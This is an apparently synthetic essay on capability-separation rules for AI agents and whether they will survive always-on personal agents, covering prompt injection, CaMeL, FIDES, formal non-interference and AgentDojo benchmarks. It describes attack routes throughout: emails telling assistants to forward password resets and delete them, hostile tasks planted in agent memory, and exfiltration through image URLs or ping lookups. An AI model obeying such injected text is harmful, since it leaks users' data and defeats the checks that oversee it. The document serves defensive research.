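# Will capability-separation rules survive fully autonomous personal AI agents?

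## What the separation rules say and what would count as their survival

Capability-separation rules are security rules for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, a browser or a command line and take several steps towards a goal. The rules cover three capabilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. An agent may combine two of these without supervision, but not all three. This restriction guards against prompt injection, an attack in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. An agent with all three capabilities can follow a stranger's instructions on a web page to gather its user's private files and send them to the stranger.

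The two best-known rules date from 2025. In June the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, told users never to combine private data, untrusted content and external communication in one system. At the end of October, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limited each unsupervised session to two capabilities. Less than a year later Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched dots. Both are personal agents, which work for one person across their accounts, often continuously and unprompted. Such an agent is useful largely because it reads its user's mail, draws on their private information and acts for them, the combination the rules restrict.

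### Why prompt injection works

Unlike other AI systems, agents turn plain-language goals into plans of several steps and connect to other software, so they can act on those plans, according to Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). They work in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes in six steps. The agent receives standing instructions from its developer and a request from its user. It may fetch background documents, and it may reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, which gives a tool's name and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software runs the tool. The result goes back into the model's context, the running text from which the model produces its next output, and the loop begins again.

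The agent's context is the weak point. A conventional program takes commands and data through separate interfaces, but an agent keeps the developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page it has just opened in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), separated only by textual markers. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of isolation, which lets untrusted text imitate trusted text and lets any text in the context affect what the agent does next. Measurements in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) indicate that the model internally represents injected text as coming from whichever role the text imitates, so a passage that passes for the user's request gains the user's authority.

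Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as code. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for language models. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions.

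Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view in December 2025. Developers can train a model to prioritise real instructions, or they can mark certain passages as data, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes these remedies as adding a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The centre prefers to treat the model as a confusable deputy, a program that an outsider can manipulate into misusing its legitimate powers. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quoted the NCSC's warning that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

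*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out a model that resists nearly every attack, and much of the dispute over the rules is about whether that would be enough. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the attacks, reports broad agreement that prompt injection can be contained in practice but not solved.

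Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into saying something its developer forbids. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as a matter of embarrassing output. A jailbreak mostly harms the vendor's reputation, while an injection harms the user. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real cases increasingly resemble social engineering, the plausible pretexts that fraudsters use on people. An injection therefore doesn't have to look like an attack, and a filter that looks for suspicious strings will find little in a polite, well-argued email.

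### The trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison described the lethal trifecta mainly for people who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for plugging tools into language models, encourages users to mix tools from different sources, and no vendor can patch a combination that a user has assembled. He therefore advises users to avoid the combination without exception. He also defines external communication broadly. An agent can put stolen data in the web address of an image it loads or of a link it shows the user to click. The trifecta covers only one harm, exfiltration, which is his word for sending private data to someone who should not have it.

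Meta drew on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The most visible difference from Willison's rule is that Meta's capability to act includes changing state as well as communicating. An agent that deletes files, makes a purchase or alters a setting has this capability even if it cannot send data to outsiders. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition because injection can do worse things than steal data. Meta also put sensitive systems next to private data, so an agent that can restart a company's servers falls under the rule even if it reads nothing confidential.

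The rule applies to a session, which ends when the agent restarts with a fresh context window. An agent may change its permissions during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the open web, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. The rule requires that no attack can get from hostile text through private data to an outside effect.

Meta presents all this as a minimum. The rule does not address an agent's ordinary mistakes, and Meta calls it a supplement to least privilege, the principle that each part of a system gets only the access its task needs. The limit is also provisional. It holds "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection", with no date and no test for when that condition is met.

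Some designs turn the idea into a fixed prohibition. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that runs after other software has proposed a set of permissions for a task. Its example company's policy forbids combining permission to read the database with permission to send external email or make web requests. When a proposed set contains both, the filter removes the email and web permissions without using a model to assess whether the task looks harmless.

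### A hostile message to an email assistant

Meta illustrates its rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. Willison describes an attack that could target such an assistant, in which a stranger writes to it directly and claims that its user wants password reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox.

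Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The agent calls its mail-reading tool, which brings the stranger's message into its context. If the model follows the instructions in that message, it makes two more tool calls, one to forward the reset emails and one to delete them. The attacker can then take over the user's other accounts, and the inbox shows no sign of it. Willison's trifecta describes the theft by forwarding, but only Meta's rule also covers the deletion, which is a change of state.

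Removing untrusted content stops the attack at the start. In Meta's version, the assistant processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the stranger's message never reaches the model. The user loses help with all other mail, including the airline's schedule change and the enquiry from a new client. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts an email program's tools more strictly. It treats contacts and drafts as trusted, because the program manages them itself, and messages and attachments as untrusted, because outsiders may have written them. Under that classification, an assistant without untrusted content could use the address book but not the inbox. Meta's looser version still accepts mail from friends, so it fails if an attacker takes over a friend's account.

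Without private data, the assistant can still be tricked by the message, but it has nothing sensitive to leak. Meta's example is a bot running in a test environment. That works for a developer but not for someone who wants help with real mail, because incoming mail is both private and untrusted. A single call to the mail-reading tool gives the assistant both capabilities.

The remaining option is to restrict the capability to act. The assistant may read everything, but it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. An injection may still get the model to write the forwarding call, but the mail software then refuses the call, or the user sees an unfamiliar address and rejects it. This stops the attacker from getting the data out, though the hostile text can still distort the summary. The user keeps the summaries and drafts but loses replies that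 go out while they are asleep. Meta's Email-Bot only reads and sends, so a limit on sending is enough for it. An assistant that can also delete needs a limit on deletion too, and one that displays images or links needs those channels closed.

For a personal agent, complying with the rules nearly always means limiting what the agent can do unattended. Willison likewise considers the outward channel the easiest capability to restrict without making a system much less useful. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant, for example, searches the web and knows the user's personal details, so it asks for confirmation before making a reservation or paying a deposit, and it does not visit web addresses it has constructed itself.

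### The exception for "reliable" validation

Meta accepts that some requests need all three capabilities in one session, but says such a session must not run autonomously. The session needs supervision, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation". Meta does not define "reliable", give an error rate, or say whether a second language model could qualify.

Much of the forecast depends on how strictly those few words are read. On a strict reading, validation means a check whose result an attacker's wording cannot change, such as a fixed list of permitted recipients. On a loose reading, it also includes an action classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action. An agent could then read a stranger's email, search the user's files and write to an unknown address in a single session, with no person involved. Its maker could still truthfully say that it follows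 the Rule of Two, even though the rule would no longer keep those capabilities separate.

Meta itself has pointed towards the loose reading. In the same post, it concedes that some popular uses will not fit the rule well, such as background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. It prefers conventional software guardrails and human approval for now, but promises research into meeting the approval requirement with "oversight agents". Others have since made bolder claims. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a classifier takes over most approvals. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison records an Anthropic employee's remark that the company should have called its August 2026 article on the subject "defeating the lethal trifecta".

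Meta's own text counts against the loose reading, because Meta promises that the rule reduces the severity of risks "deterministically". A classifier cannot do that. It is a probabilistic check that is usually right, but a persistent attacker may be able to get past it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives stricter guidance: a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request should not decide how risky the request is, because that content could manipulate the model into giving a low rating. AWS wants fixed logic to make the final decision, with a model's assessment as an optional input. A classifier that sees only the proposed action, and never the untrusted content, would avoid part of this objection but would have less information about why the agent proposed the action.

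Human approval is fallible too. Meta's post mentions users who blindly confirm a warning, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta executives worry about people approving requests by reflex. A good classifier may well stop more attacks than a tired user. The separation rules could therefore fall out of use while security improves, so whether they survive is a separate question from whether users are safe.

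### What full autonomy adds

In the email example, a user asks for a summary and presumably reads it. A fully autonomous agent works without that user. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes always-on agents that can work on their own, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that they take on ongoing responsibility across the apps a user connects and keep looking for ways to help. Because such an agent is always running, it can encounter a hostile message at any hour. Because it acts without a request, there may be no instruction to compare a suspicious action against. And because its memory lasts between sessions, an attacker's words can carry over into a session in which the agent never read the original message.

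Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, tested the effect of memory with 101 attack tasks. They used Nanobot, an open-source agent that keeps a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks, with a timer that wakes it every half hour by default. In a typical attack, an email tells the agent to add a "weekly tracking" job to its task list. Nothing harmful happens in that session. Later the timer wakes the agent, which reads its list and sends private data to the attacker. The share of attempts in which the agent wrote down the hostile task ranged from 3.3% with GPT-5.4 to 93.3% with Qwen3-235B. Once the task was on the list, the agents usually carried it out, about as often in the fifth later session as in the first. Xu and colleagues also told three of the models that they could inspect and edit their stored notes, but none removed an entry. All the models tested are older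 than today's best, so the rates may have fallen, but this route of attack does not depend on any one model.

This is a problem for a rule that counts capabilities per session. The session that reads the email may be unable to communicate externally. The session that the timer starts may read only the agent's notes and the user's files, and so appear free of untrusted content. Each session stays within the limit of two, but together they complete the attack. Counting memory writes as state changes would close the gap, as would treating any notes the agent makes after reading untrusted content as untrusted. Meta's post doesn't settle either point. Within a day of the post, a security researcher raised the problem in a commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), asking whether "change state" includes the agent's internal state. In some products, a session hardly ever ends. *Mind Your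 HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) reports that, according to the documentation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, scheduled background runs share a session with the user's conversation by default.

### Persistence, erosion and mandate

A forecast needs outcomes that an outsider can check. Three will do, and they are not exclusive.

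- The rules persist if leading personal agents, in their default settings, block the combination of all three capabilities or require human approval for it.
- The rules erode if leading personal agents combine all three capabilities by default, with only probabilistic checks between a hostile message and its effect.
- The rules are mandated if a binding legal rule requires separation.

The test is what happens when a new user connects a mail account to the email assistant, changes no settings and asks for help with the inbox. A stranger then sends a message instructing the agent to send private mail to an address the user has never mentioned. If a fixed limit stops the sending, or if the agent always has to ask the user first, the rules have survived in that product. If the only safeguard is the judgement of a model, either the agent itself or a classifier, the rules have eroded.

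Real products will fall between these cases, and the usual difficulty will be an agent that asks for approval only some of the time. Its classification then depends on how it decides when to ask. If it asks under a fixed condition, such as whenever a recipient is outside the user's contacts, it still counts as separation. If a classifier picks which actions seem risky enough to show the user, the human check is only as reliable as the classifier, and the product counts as erosion. Similarly, standing permission to answer known contacts keeps the agent's actions narrowly limited, while standing permission to send any email restores the full combination.

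Meta's expiry condition also complicates classification. If models could reliably refuse injections, companies could drop the separation and say the rule had served its purpose. This would look like erosion from outside, and it is erosion under the definitions above. Whether it was justified would depend on how well the replacement safeguards resisted determined attackers.

"Mandate" also has a narrow meaning here, a binding rule that requires separation. Government advice, voluntary standards and company frameworks don't count because they aren't binding. Nor does a law that demands "appropriate" security without mentioning separation, because it lets the company choose the method. A mandate could also exist in one jurisdiction, or for one kind of data, while consumer products elsewhere dropped separation.

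Such splits are likely, and one already exists within a single product. ChatGPT has an optional Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound network requests so that a successful injection cannot easily send data out. Willison approves of it because the limits do not depend on a model's judgement. He also quotes OpenAI's security chief, who says the mode is not meant for everyone and recommends it to people at elevated risk. An opt-in setting provides real separation for those who turn it on, but it leaves the default unchanged. A bank might insist on strict limits for its staff while the same company's consumer agent has none.

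The software around a session can also enforce separation, even when the session appears to hold all three capabilities. A separate service can hold the passwords and never show them to the model. A sandbox, an enclosed environment, can restrict which files and programs the agent reaches, and egress control can limit where data may go. OpenAI lists trusted control services, sandboxing, separate agent identities and automatic review for its own persistent agents. Measures like these can keep a hijacked agent from taking over the machine it runs on or stealing its user's login details. They do much less about the stranger's email, because a sandbox that lets the agent send mail also lets it send stolen data in that mail.

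## What theory says separation can guarantee, and which tasks it rules out

A sandbox that lets an agent send mail cannot distinguish a message the user wants from one that leaks private data. To make that distinction, software outside the model has to track where a message's contents came from and who may receive them. Several existing designs keep these records, and some come with proofs. Theory also identifies tasks that an agent cannot do without giving up part of the protection.

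### Why the limit belongs outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, recommends treating the model the way an operating system treats an ordinary program, as a component that may misbehave at any time. The model proposes actions, and a reference monitor, which is conventional software, checks each one against a written policy and permits or rejects it. The check is the same whether a bad proposal came from an attacker's email, a misread request or a fault in the model's training.

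Neither a model's resistance to injection nor a classifier's judgement can guarantee that an attack will fail. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, argues that a defence with a 99% detection rate fails by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the 1% it misses. A blocked channel avoids this problem because it stays blocked whatever the model outputs.

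A written policy is also easier to improve than a model. Engineers can read it and check it against a specification. If they narrow the set of permitted actions, everything they excluded before stays excluded, which retraining a model does not guarantee.

These advantages depend on the monitor covering every route by which data can leave. Claude Code once required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it let `ping`, a network test, run without approval. Before contacting a site, `ping` looks up its address, and an attacker could receive stolen data through that lookup. The policy also has to be right, because the monitor will enforce even a careless rule.

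### Non-interference

The strictest guarantee is non-interference, which the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. Applied to an agent, it requires that untrusted input not change which protected actions occur, and that secret data not change what an outsider sees.

In symbols, let q be the user's request, u the untrusted content the agent reads and s the user's secrets. Let A(q, u, s) be the sequence of protected actions the agent takes, and O(q, u, s) everything an outsider can observe. With any randomness in the model held fixed, non-interference requires that for all u, u′, s and s′:

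- **Integrity:** A(q, u, s) = A(q, u′, s)
- **Confidentiality:** O(q, u, s) = O(q, u, s′)

Integrity means the email assistant sends and deletes the same messages whether a stranger's email is a lunch invitation or an attack. Confidentiality means the contents of the user's files don't affect whether the stranger gets a reply or what it says.

The Rule of Two gives a rough version of this. An agent that reads no untrusted content satisfies integrity because there is no u to vary, and an agent with no secrets satisfies confidentiality because there is no secret to vary. An agent that cannot act or communicate satisfies both. Giving up any one capability therefore secures at least one of the two conditions, but often only one. For example, an attacker can still take control of an agent that browses the web and posts messages without access to private data, and make it post spam.

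Full non-interference is stricter than most users want. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with its user's availability. Doing this job breaks integrity, because the replies depend on what strangers write, and confidentiality, because they depend on the user's calendar. Security engineers handle such cases with exceptions. Declassification permits the release of particular secrets, and endorsement lets particular untrusted data count as trusted. Much of the difference between designs for AI agents is in who decides on these exceptions and when.

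### Two models and a controller

Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (April 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

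Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email and store it as $VAR1, then send the text to the quarantined model for a summary. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, and the privileged model has the controller show it to the user. The privileged model sees only the two variable names. If the email contains an order to forward password resets, the only model that reads the order cannot forward anything.

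This pattern's only check is that the controller keeps the quarantined model's text away from the planner, and it has no labels for origin or secrecy. Willison lets the planner see answers from a fixed set, such as a category, because the controller can verify that they belong to the set.

Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. He also saw that a hostile summary could still trick the user into leaking private data. The summary might contain the data as a code, alongside a promise of a funny picture for anyone who pastes the code into a certain website.

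Google DeepMind later found a more basic flaw. The pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values those actions use. If the planner needs Bob's email address, it has to get it from the quarantined model, and an injection can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The planner sees only a variable name, so it sends Bob's document to the attacker.

### Bob's document in CaMeL

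DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a custom interpreter. The privileged model uses only the user's request to write the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to each variable. These record the value's source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags on the inputs against a security policy.

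Suppose the user says, "Send the document Bob asked for to the address in his email." Adapted from the sample program in Willison's account, the plan might look like this:

```
email    = get_last_email(sender="Bob")
doc_name = query_quarantined_llm("Which document does [email] ask for?")
address  = query_quarantined_llm("Which address does [email] give?")
document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
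```

Values derived from untrusted content are called tainted. The taint passes from the email to everything that the program computes from it.

| Value | Origin | Status | What a sensible policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `email` | Inbox | Tainted | Allows the agent to read it |
| `doc_name` | Quarantined model's reading of the email | Tainted | Allows a lookup in the user's own files |
| `address` | Quarantined model's reading of the email | Tainted | Allows it as a recipient if the user already trusts it, and otherwise asks |
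| `document` | User's files, selected by `doc_name` | Private, and its selection is tainted | Allows it to go to people who may read it, and otherwise asks |

If an attacker puts an order in the email to forward the user's password resets, nothing happens, because the program has no line that forwards them and the email cannot add one.

In the second, the text gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The recipient is tainted and unknown, so the interpreter stops and prompts the user. The same prompt would appear if Bob had really changed his address, and only the user can tell the two cases apart.

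The third attack is harder to stop. The text gives Bob's real address but names the user's tax return instead of the project plan, perhaps because someone has taken over Bob's account. A policy that checks only the recipient allows the message. A policy that also checks who may read the document blocks it, unless Bob already has access to the tax return. But people usually ask for documents they don't have, so this stricter policy would block the legitimate request too. The user therefore has to decide, and needs a prompt that shows both the recipient and the document to decide sensibly.

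CaMeL asks the user for approval under fixed conditions, so the separation rules would survive in an agent built this way, even though it combines all three capabilities. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper describes AgentDojo, a standard benchmark, as effectively solved but says that prompt injection is not, partly because of the burden on users. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself.

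### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL's planner writes its program before any tool has returned a result, so it cannot revise the plan based on an email's contents. FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), is more flexible. Its agent chooses its next step after each result, as ordinary agents do, while software around it keeps two labels on every piece of data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read it.

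When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both original labels. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is therefore untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file and Bob, Carla and David may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both. For data z derived from x and y, the rule is written ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where ℓ is the label and ⊔ combines two labels in this way.

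The model's context has a label too, and whatever the model writes inherits it. Before each tool call, a policy engine applies rules to the labels. One rule permits a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. Another permits an outgoing message only if every recipient is allowed to read the data in it. A policy can require calls to a given tool to satisfy both rules, or accept either one.

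Under these rules alone, the first email the agent opened would make its context untrusted and leave it unable to act. FIDES therefore borrows from the dual-model pattern. When a result has a stricter label than the context, the planner sees only a variable name. If the planner opens the variable, the stricter label applies to its context from then on. The planner can also send a question to a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no drawn from a hostile email gives the attacker one bit of influence, too little to convey an instruction, and a policy may accept it.

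Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to check three emails for a meeting proposal and add it to the calendar if there is one. The quarantined model returns yes or no. If yes, the planner has it extract the details into a second variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without seeing its contents. The email can influence whether the agent acts and what the calendar entry contains, but it cannot switch the agent to a different tool.

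FIDES's confidentiality guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is weaker than non-interference. It stops the agent from copying a secret into a message to the wrong person, but an outsider could still infer something from which tools the agent calls and in what order. Costa and colleagues say full non-interference would essentially mean banning outward calls after the agent has read anything secret. Meta's session rule has much the same effect when an agent gives up communication before it opens internal systems.

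### Security relative to an agent that never obeys

The calendar assistant shows that a useful standard must allow intended disclosures without requiring anyone to list them for each task. Dongol proposed such a standard in November 2026. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that carries out the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if all its leaks also occur in the reference agent.

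More exactly, let O be what an attacker observes of the real agent and R what the attacker observes of the reference agent. If some content u lets the attacker tell two possible secrets s and s′ apart, so that O(q, u, s) ≠ O(q, u, s′), then some content v, possibly different from u, must give R(q, v, s) ≠ R(q, v, s′). The calendar assistant passes when a stranger's email says "send your calendar", because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent reveal the same information. The assistant fails if it also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, because no email makes the reference agent send it.

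Dongol points out a loophole in the standard. Suppose an agent tells strangers whether their guess at a secret number is correct. An injection that reveals the whole number still counts as relatively secure, because for any two numbers, some guess would distinguish them. A stricter definition closes the loophole by fixing the reference agent's input before anyone knows the secrets.

Dongol's main result, the fence theorem, applies to a monitor that revokes every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads its first untrusted item, and never gives those tools back. With such a monitor, every plan is relatively secure in the content and order of the messages the attacker sees. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys an injection. Within those limits, the attacker may choose which texts the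 model treats as instructions. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the proofs.

Security depends on when the agent gives up its sending tool. If it reads an email, opens a secret file and only then gives up the tool, the secret can leak in between. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before opening the file is still too late to protect anything already in the agent's memory. Dongol also gives what amounts to a formal case of the lethal trifecta. An agent that knows its user's account number is secure if it has only an inbox or can only fetch web pages, but it leaks the number if it has both abilities.

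Dongol judged 25 small example agents by this standard. The agents in the table isolate the main ideas of the defences but do not reproduce the full systems.

| Defence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model to ignore instructions in it | Leaks | A worst-case model can obey the text despite any marking |
| Dual-model pattern without tags | Leaks | The quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply that the plan then sends |
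| Dual-model pattern with CaMeL-style tags | Secure if refused requests stay hidden | The monitor blocks every reply based on private notes, including honest ones |
| The same tags, where the plan branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks | The plan sends 1 or 0, both harmless in themselves, but the choice reveals a private fact |
| User approves the next use of the sending tool | Leaks | An injected message can use up the approval first |
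| User approves the exact message | Secure against an attacker who cannot see timing | The monitor allows nothing except that message |

Dongol did not model CaMeL's stricter mode, which is designed to close the branching leak. If one label covers the whole context, FIDES's rule for consequential actions corresponds to the fence.

The proofs cover only agents that fix their plan before they read anything untrusted. In the usual agent loop, the model picks each call as it goes, so there is no plan for a reference agent to follow, and Dongol leaves such agents out. The proofs also cover only leaks, so an injection that deletes the user's files without revealing anything doesn't count against an agent. For the typical personal agent, the theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to how its maker would have to rebuild it than as evidence of how safe it is.

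### Tasks that separation rules out

Costa and colleagues divide tasks by whether the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. "Send my three latest emails to Ann" is data-independent, because the same calls work whatever the emails contain. "Summarise my three latest emails and send Ann the summary" is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary. A task is data-dependent if different contents require different calls or responses.

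"Do what this email asks" is the extreme case. If one honest email asks for a meeting and another asks for a refund, the agent must act differently on each to do the task correctly. That means A(q, u, s) ≠ A(q, u′, s), which integrity forbids, so better engineering cannot remove the conflict. A designer can only limit which actions an email can trigger or have someone approve the action.

Narrowing works when the possible actions are few. FIDES can have the quarantined model choose from a list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the message. The email's content can then influence which action the model chooses but can't add a new one. This covers a good deal of routine correspondence, but not a colleague's email with six unrelated requests or a web page that explains how to use an unfamiliar service.

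Such tasks are common. Wang and colleagues describe several ways in which a task can depend on what the agent finds:

- filling in a value, such as an account number
- deciding between branches of an if-else instruction
- calculating something, such as the cheapest offer
- following instructions in a file because the user said to

One survey of 41 defences judged 34 unable to support tasks that require the agent to follow instructions found in the data it reads, because those defences accept only the user's prompt as a source of authority. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks in AgentDojo as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of the Slack messaging tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocks the resulting payments, as its policy requires.

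The alternative is to ask the user, and how much work that takes depends on what the agent asks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. Prudentia's planner is given the policies and can ask the user to endorse untrusted data before the planner reads it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, an agent that reads it without endorsement must get approval for ten separate actions. If the user endorses the email first, the agent can carry out all ten after that single question. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks with no human involvement, compared with 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action.

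Endorsement reduces the number of questions a user has to answer, but each answer matters more. A user who endorses the list approves the hostile seventh item along with the other nine. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer the same shortcut for private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

This limits how far strict separation can go in a personal agent. A user who has an agent handle incoming mail overnight wants it to act on requests that nobody has read. Under the strict rules, it can handle the ones that fit a menu and go to known people, and the rest wait until morning. Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* quotes a research paper's broader conclusion that general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide reliable safety guarantees as long as agents and their defences rely on current language models.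 That paper recommends building agents that can do less.

### Poisoned values, spreading labels and memory

Even when a task fits the rules, untrusted values can do harm inside a plan the user has authorised. If the user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the agent is right to use the payment tool, so an attacker needs only to change the account number. In the calendar example, a hostile email could add a participant to the meeting, since the details come from the email and the planner never sees them. A policy can require trusted values for sensitive fields, but a new supplier's account number always comes from outside, so the agent would have to ask the user about every new supplier.

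Labels also tend to spread. Software cannot yet determine which parts of a model's context influenced its output, so the output has to carry the restrictions of everything the model read. Suppose an assistant reads a message from an airline, which the user and the airline may see, and one from a client, which the user and the client may see. Only the user may then see what the assistant writes, so even a reply to the client confirming a date breaks the rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and treats it as an open research problem. One idea for detecting an input's influence is to remove it, run the model again and see whether the model's action changes. Hiding data behind variables postpones the problem until the planner has to read the data.

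Dongol's proofs assume that a new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted content, but long-term memory breaks that assumption. Dongol modelled a reported attack on ChatGPT in which a web page planted an instruction in the chatbot's long-term memory. In later conversations, the instruction made ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained the user's messages. In Dongol's version of the attack, the agent leaks the messages because the monitor restores the image tool at the start of each session and doesn't count loading the memory as an untrusted read.

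The agent becomes secure if the monitor treats its memory as untrusted. But a personal agent loads its memory at the start of nearly every session, so it would lose its outward tools before it had done anything. Labelling each note separately would restrict the agent less. FIDES already labels stored data, so a note drawn from a stranger's email could stay untrusted for as long as the agent keeps it. Harmless notes, such as a flight time copied from an airline's message, would also stay untrusted until the user endorsed them. As the agent keeps running, more of what it knows about its user would become restricted.

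### The comparison with human assistants

Human assistants hold all three capabilities. They read letters from strangers, know their employer's diary and finances, and send messages in the employer's name. Nobody requires them to satisfy non-interference, because an assistant who may not act on what a letter says cannot deal with the post. They rely on judgement instead. The argument goes that if models come to judge messages as well as a good assistant does, separation rules will hold software to a stricter standard than staff.

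This argument succeeds against non-interference as a general standard, and relative security partly accommodates it by allowing disclosures that belong to the task. The argument is weaker as a case for relying on judgement alone, because even people who know the tricks fall for fraudulent messages. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack in March 2025 when he was tired from jet lag. This one case shows that expertise doesn't always prevent such mistakes, though not how often they happen.

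Employers also back up their staff's judgement with rules. Many require a second signature on large payments, restrict who can open personnel files and tell staff to confirm a change of bank details by phone. These limits are external to the employee, so they still apply when the employee has been fooled. One of the design principles in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is that a good security architecture has to account for human error.

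Unlike a human assistant, a model doesn't get tired, it can check every sender's address with the same care, and its developer can correct all copies at once. It may well become better than most people at spotting ordinary fraud. But an attacker can open an account with the same model, test a thousand versions of a message in private, and send the one that works to everyone who uses that model. An attacker can't do this with a human assistant, because there is no copy to practice on. A model's success rate on ordinary fraudulent mail is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a message that an attacker has already tested on it.

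The comparison supports treating an agent like a new employee, who has discretion over routine matters but fixed limits on payments, unfamiliar recipients and sensitive files. To justify dropping the limits, a developer would need to show that its model resists attackers who have had time to practise on it.

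## Benchmark tests of agents built with separated parts

Researchers test the security and usefulness of separated agents together, because an agent that blocks every attack is of little use if it can no longer do its job. Many use AgentDojo, a set of simulated accounts in which an agent does ordinary chores while encountering planted text meant to redirect it. Results since 2025 depend heavily on how much text the part that reads is allowed to pass to the part that acts.

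### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four settings: an office workspace (email, calendar and files), a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank account. It includes 97 tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file or booking the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. It also includes goals for an attacker, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

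The benchmark pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same setting. The first version had 629 pairs and the version that *SecOPD* (2026) describes has 949, so scores from different years are not strictly comparable. In each run, the agent receives the user's request, calls tools and comes across the planted text in an email, file or web page. Ordinary code then checks the accounts to see whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got any money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not want to use a language model as the judge because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

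AgentDojo reports three scores:

- the share of tasks the agent completes when there is no attack
- the share it completes while under attack
- the attack success rate

The last two scores can both count the same run, since an agent can pay the right bill and then also pay the attacker. A low attack success rate means little without the other scores, because an agent that does nothing has a rate of zero.

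### CaMeL's scores and what came after

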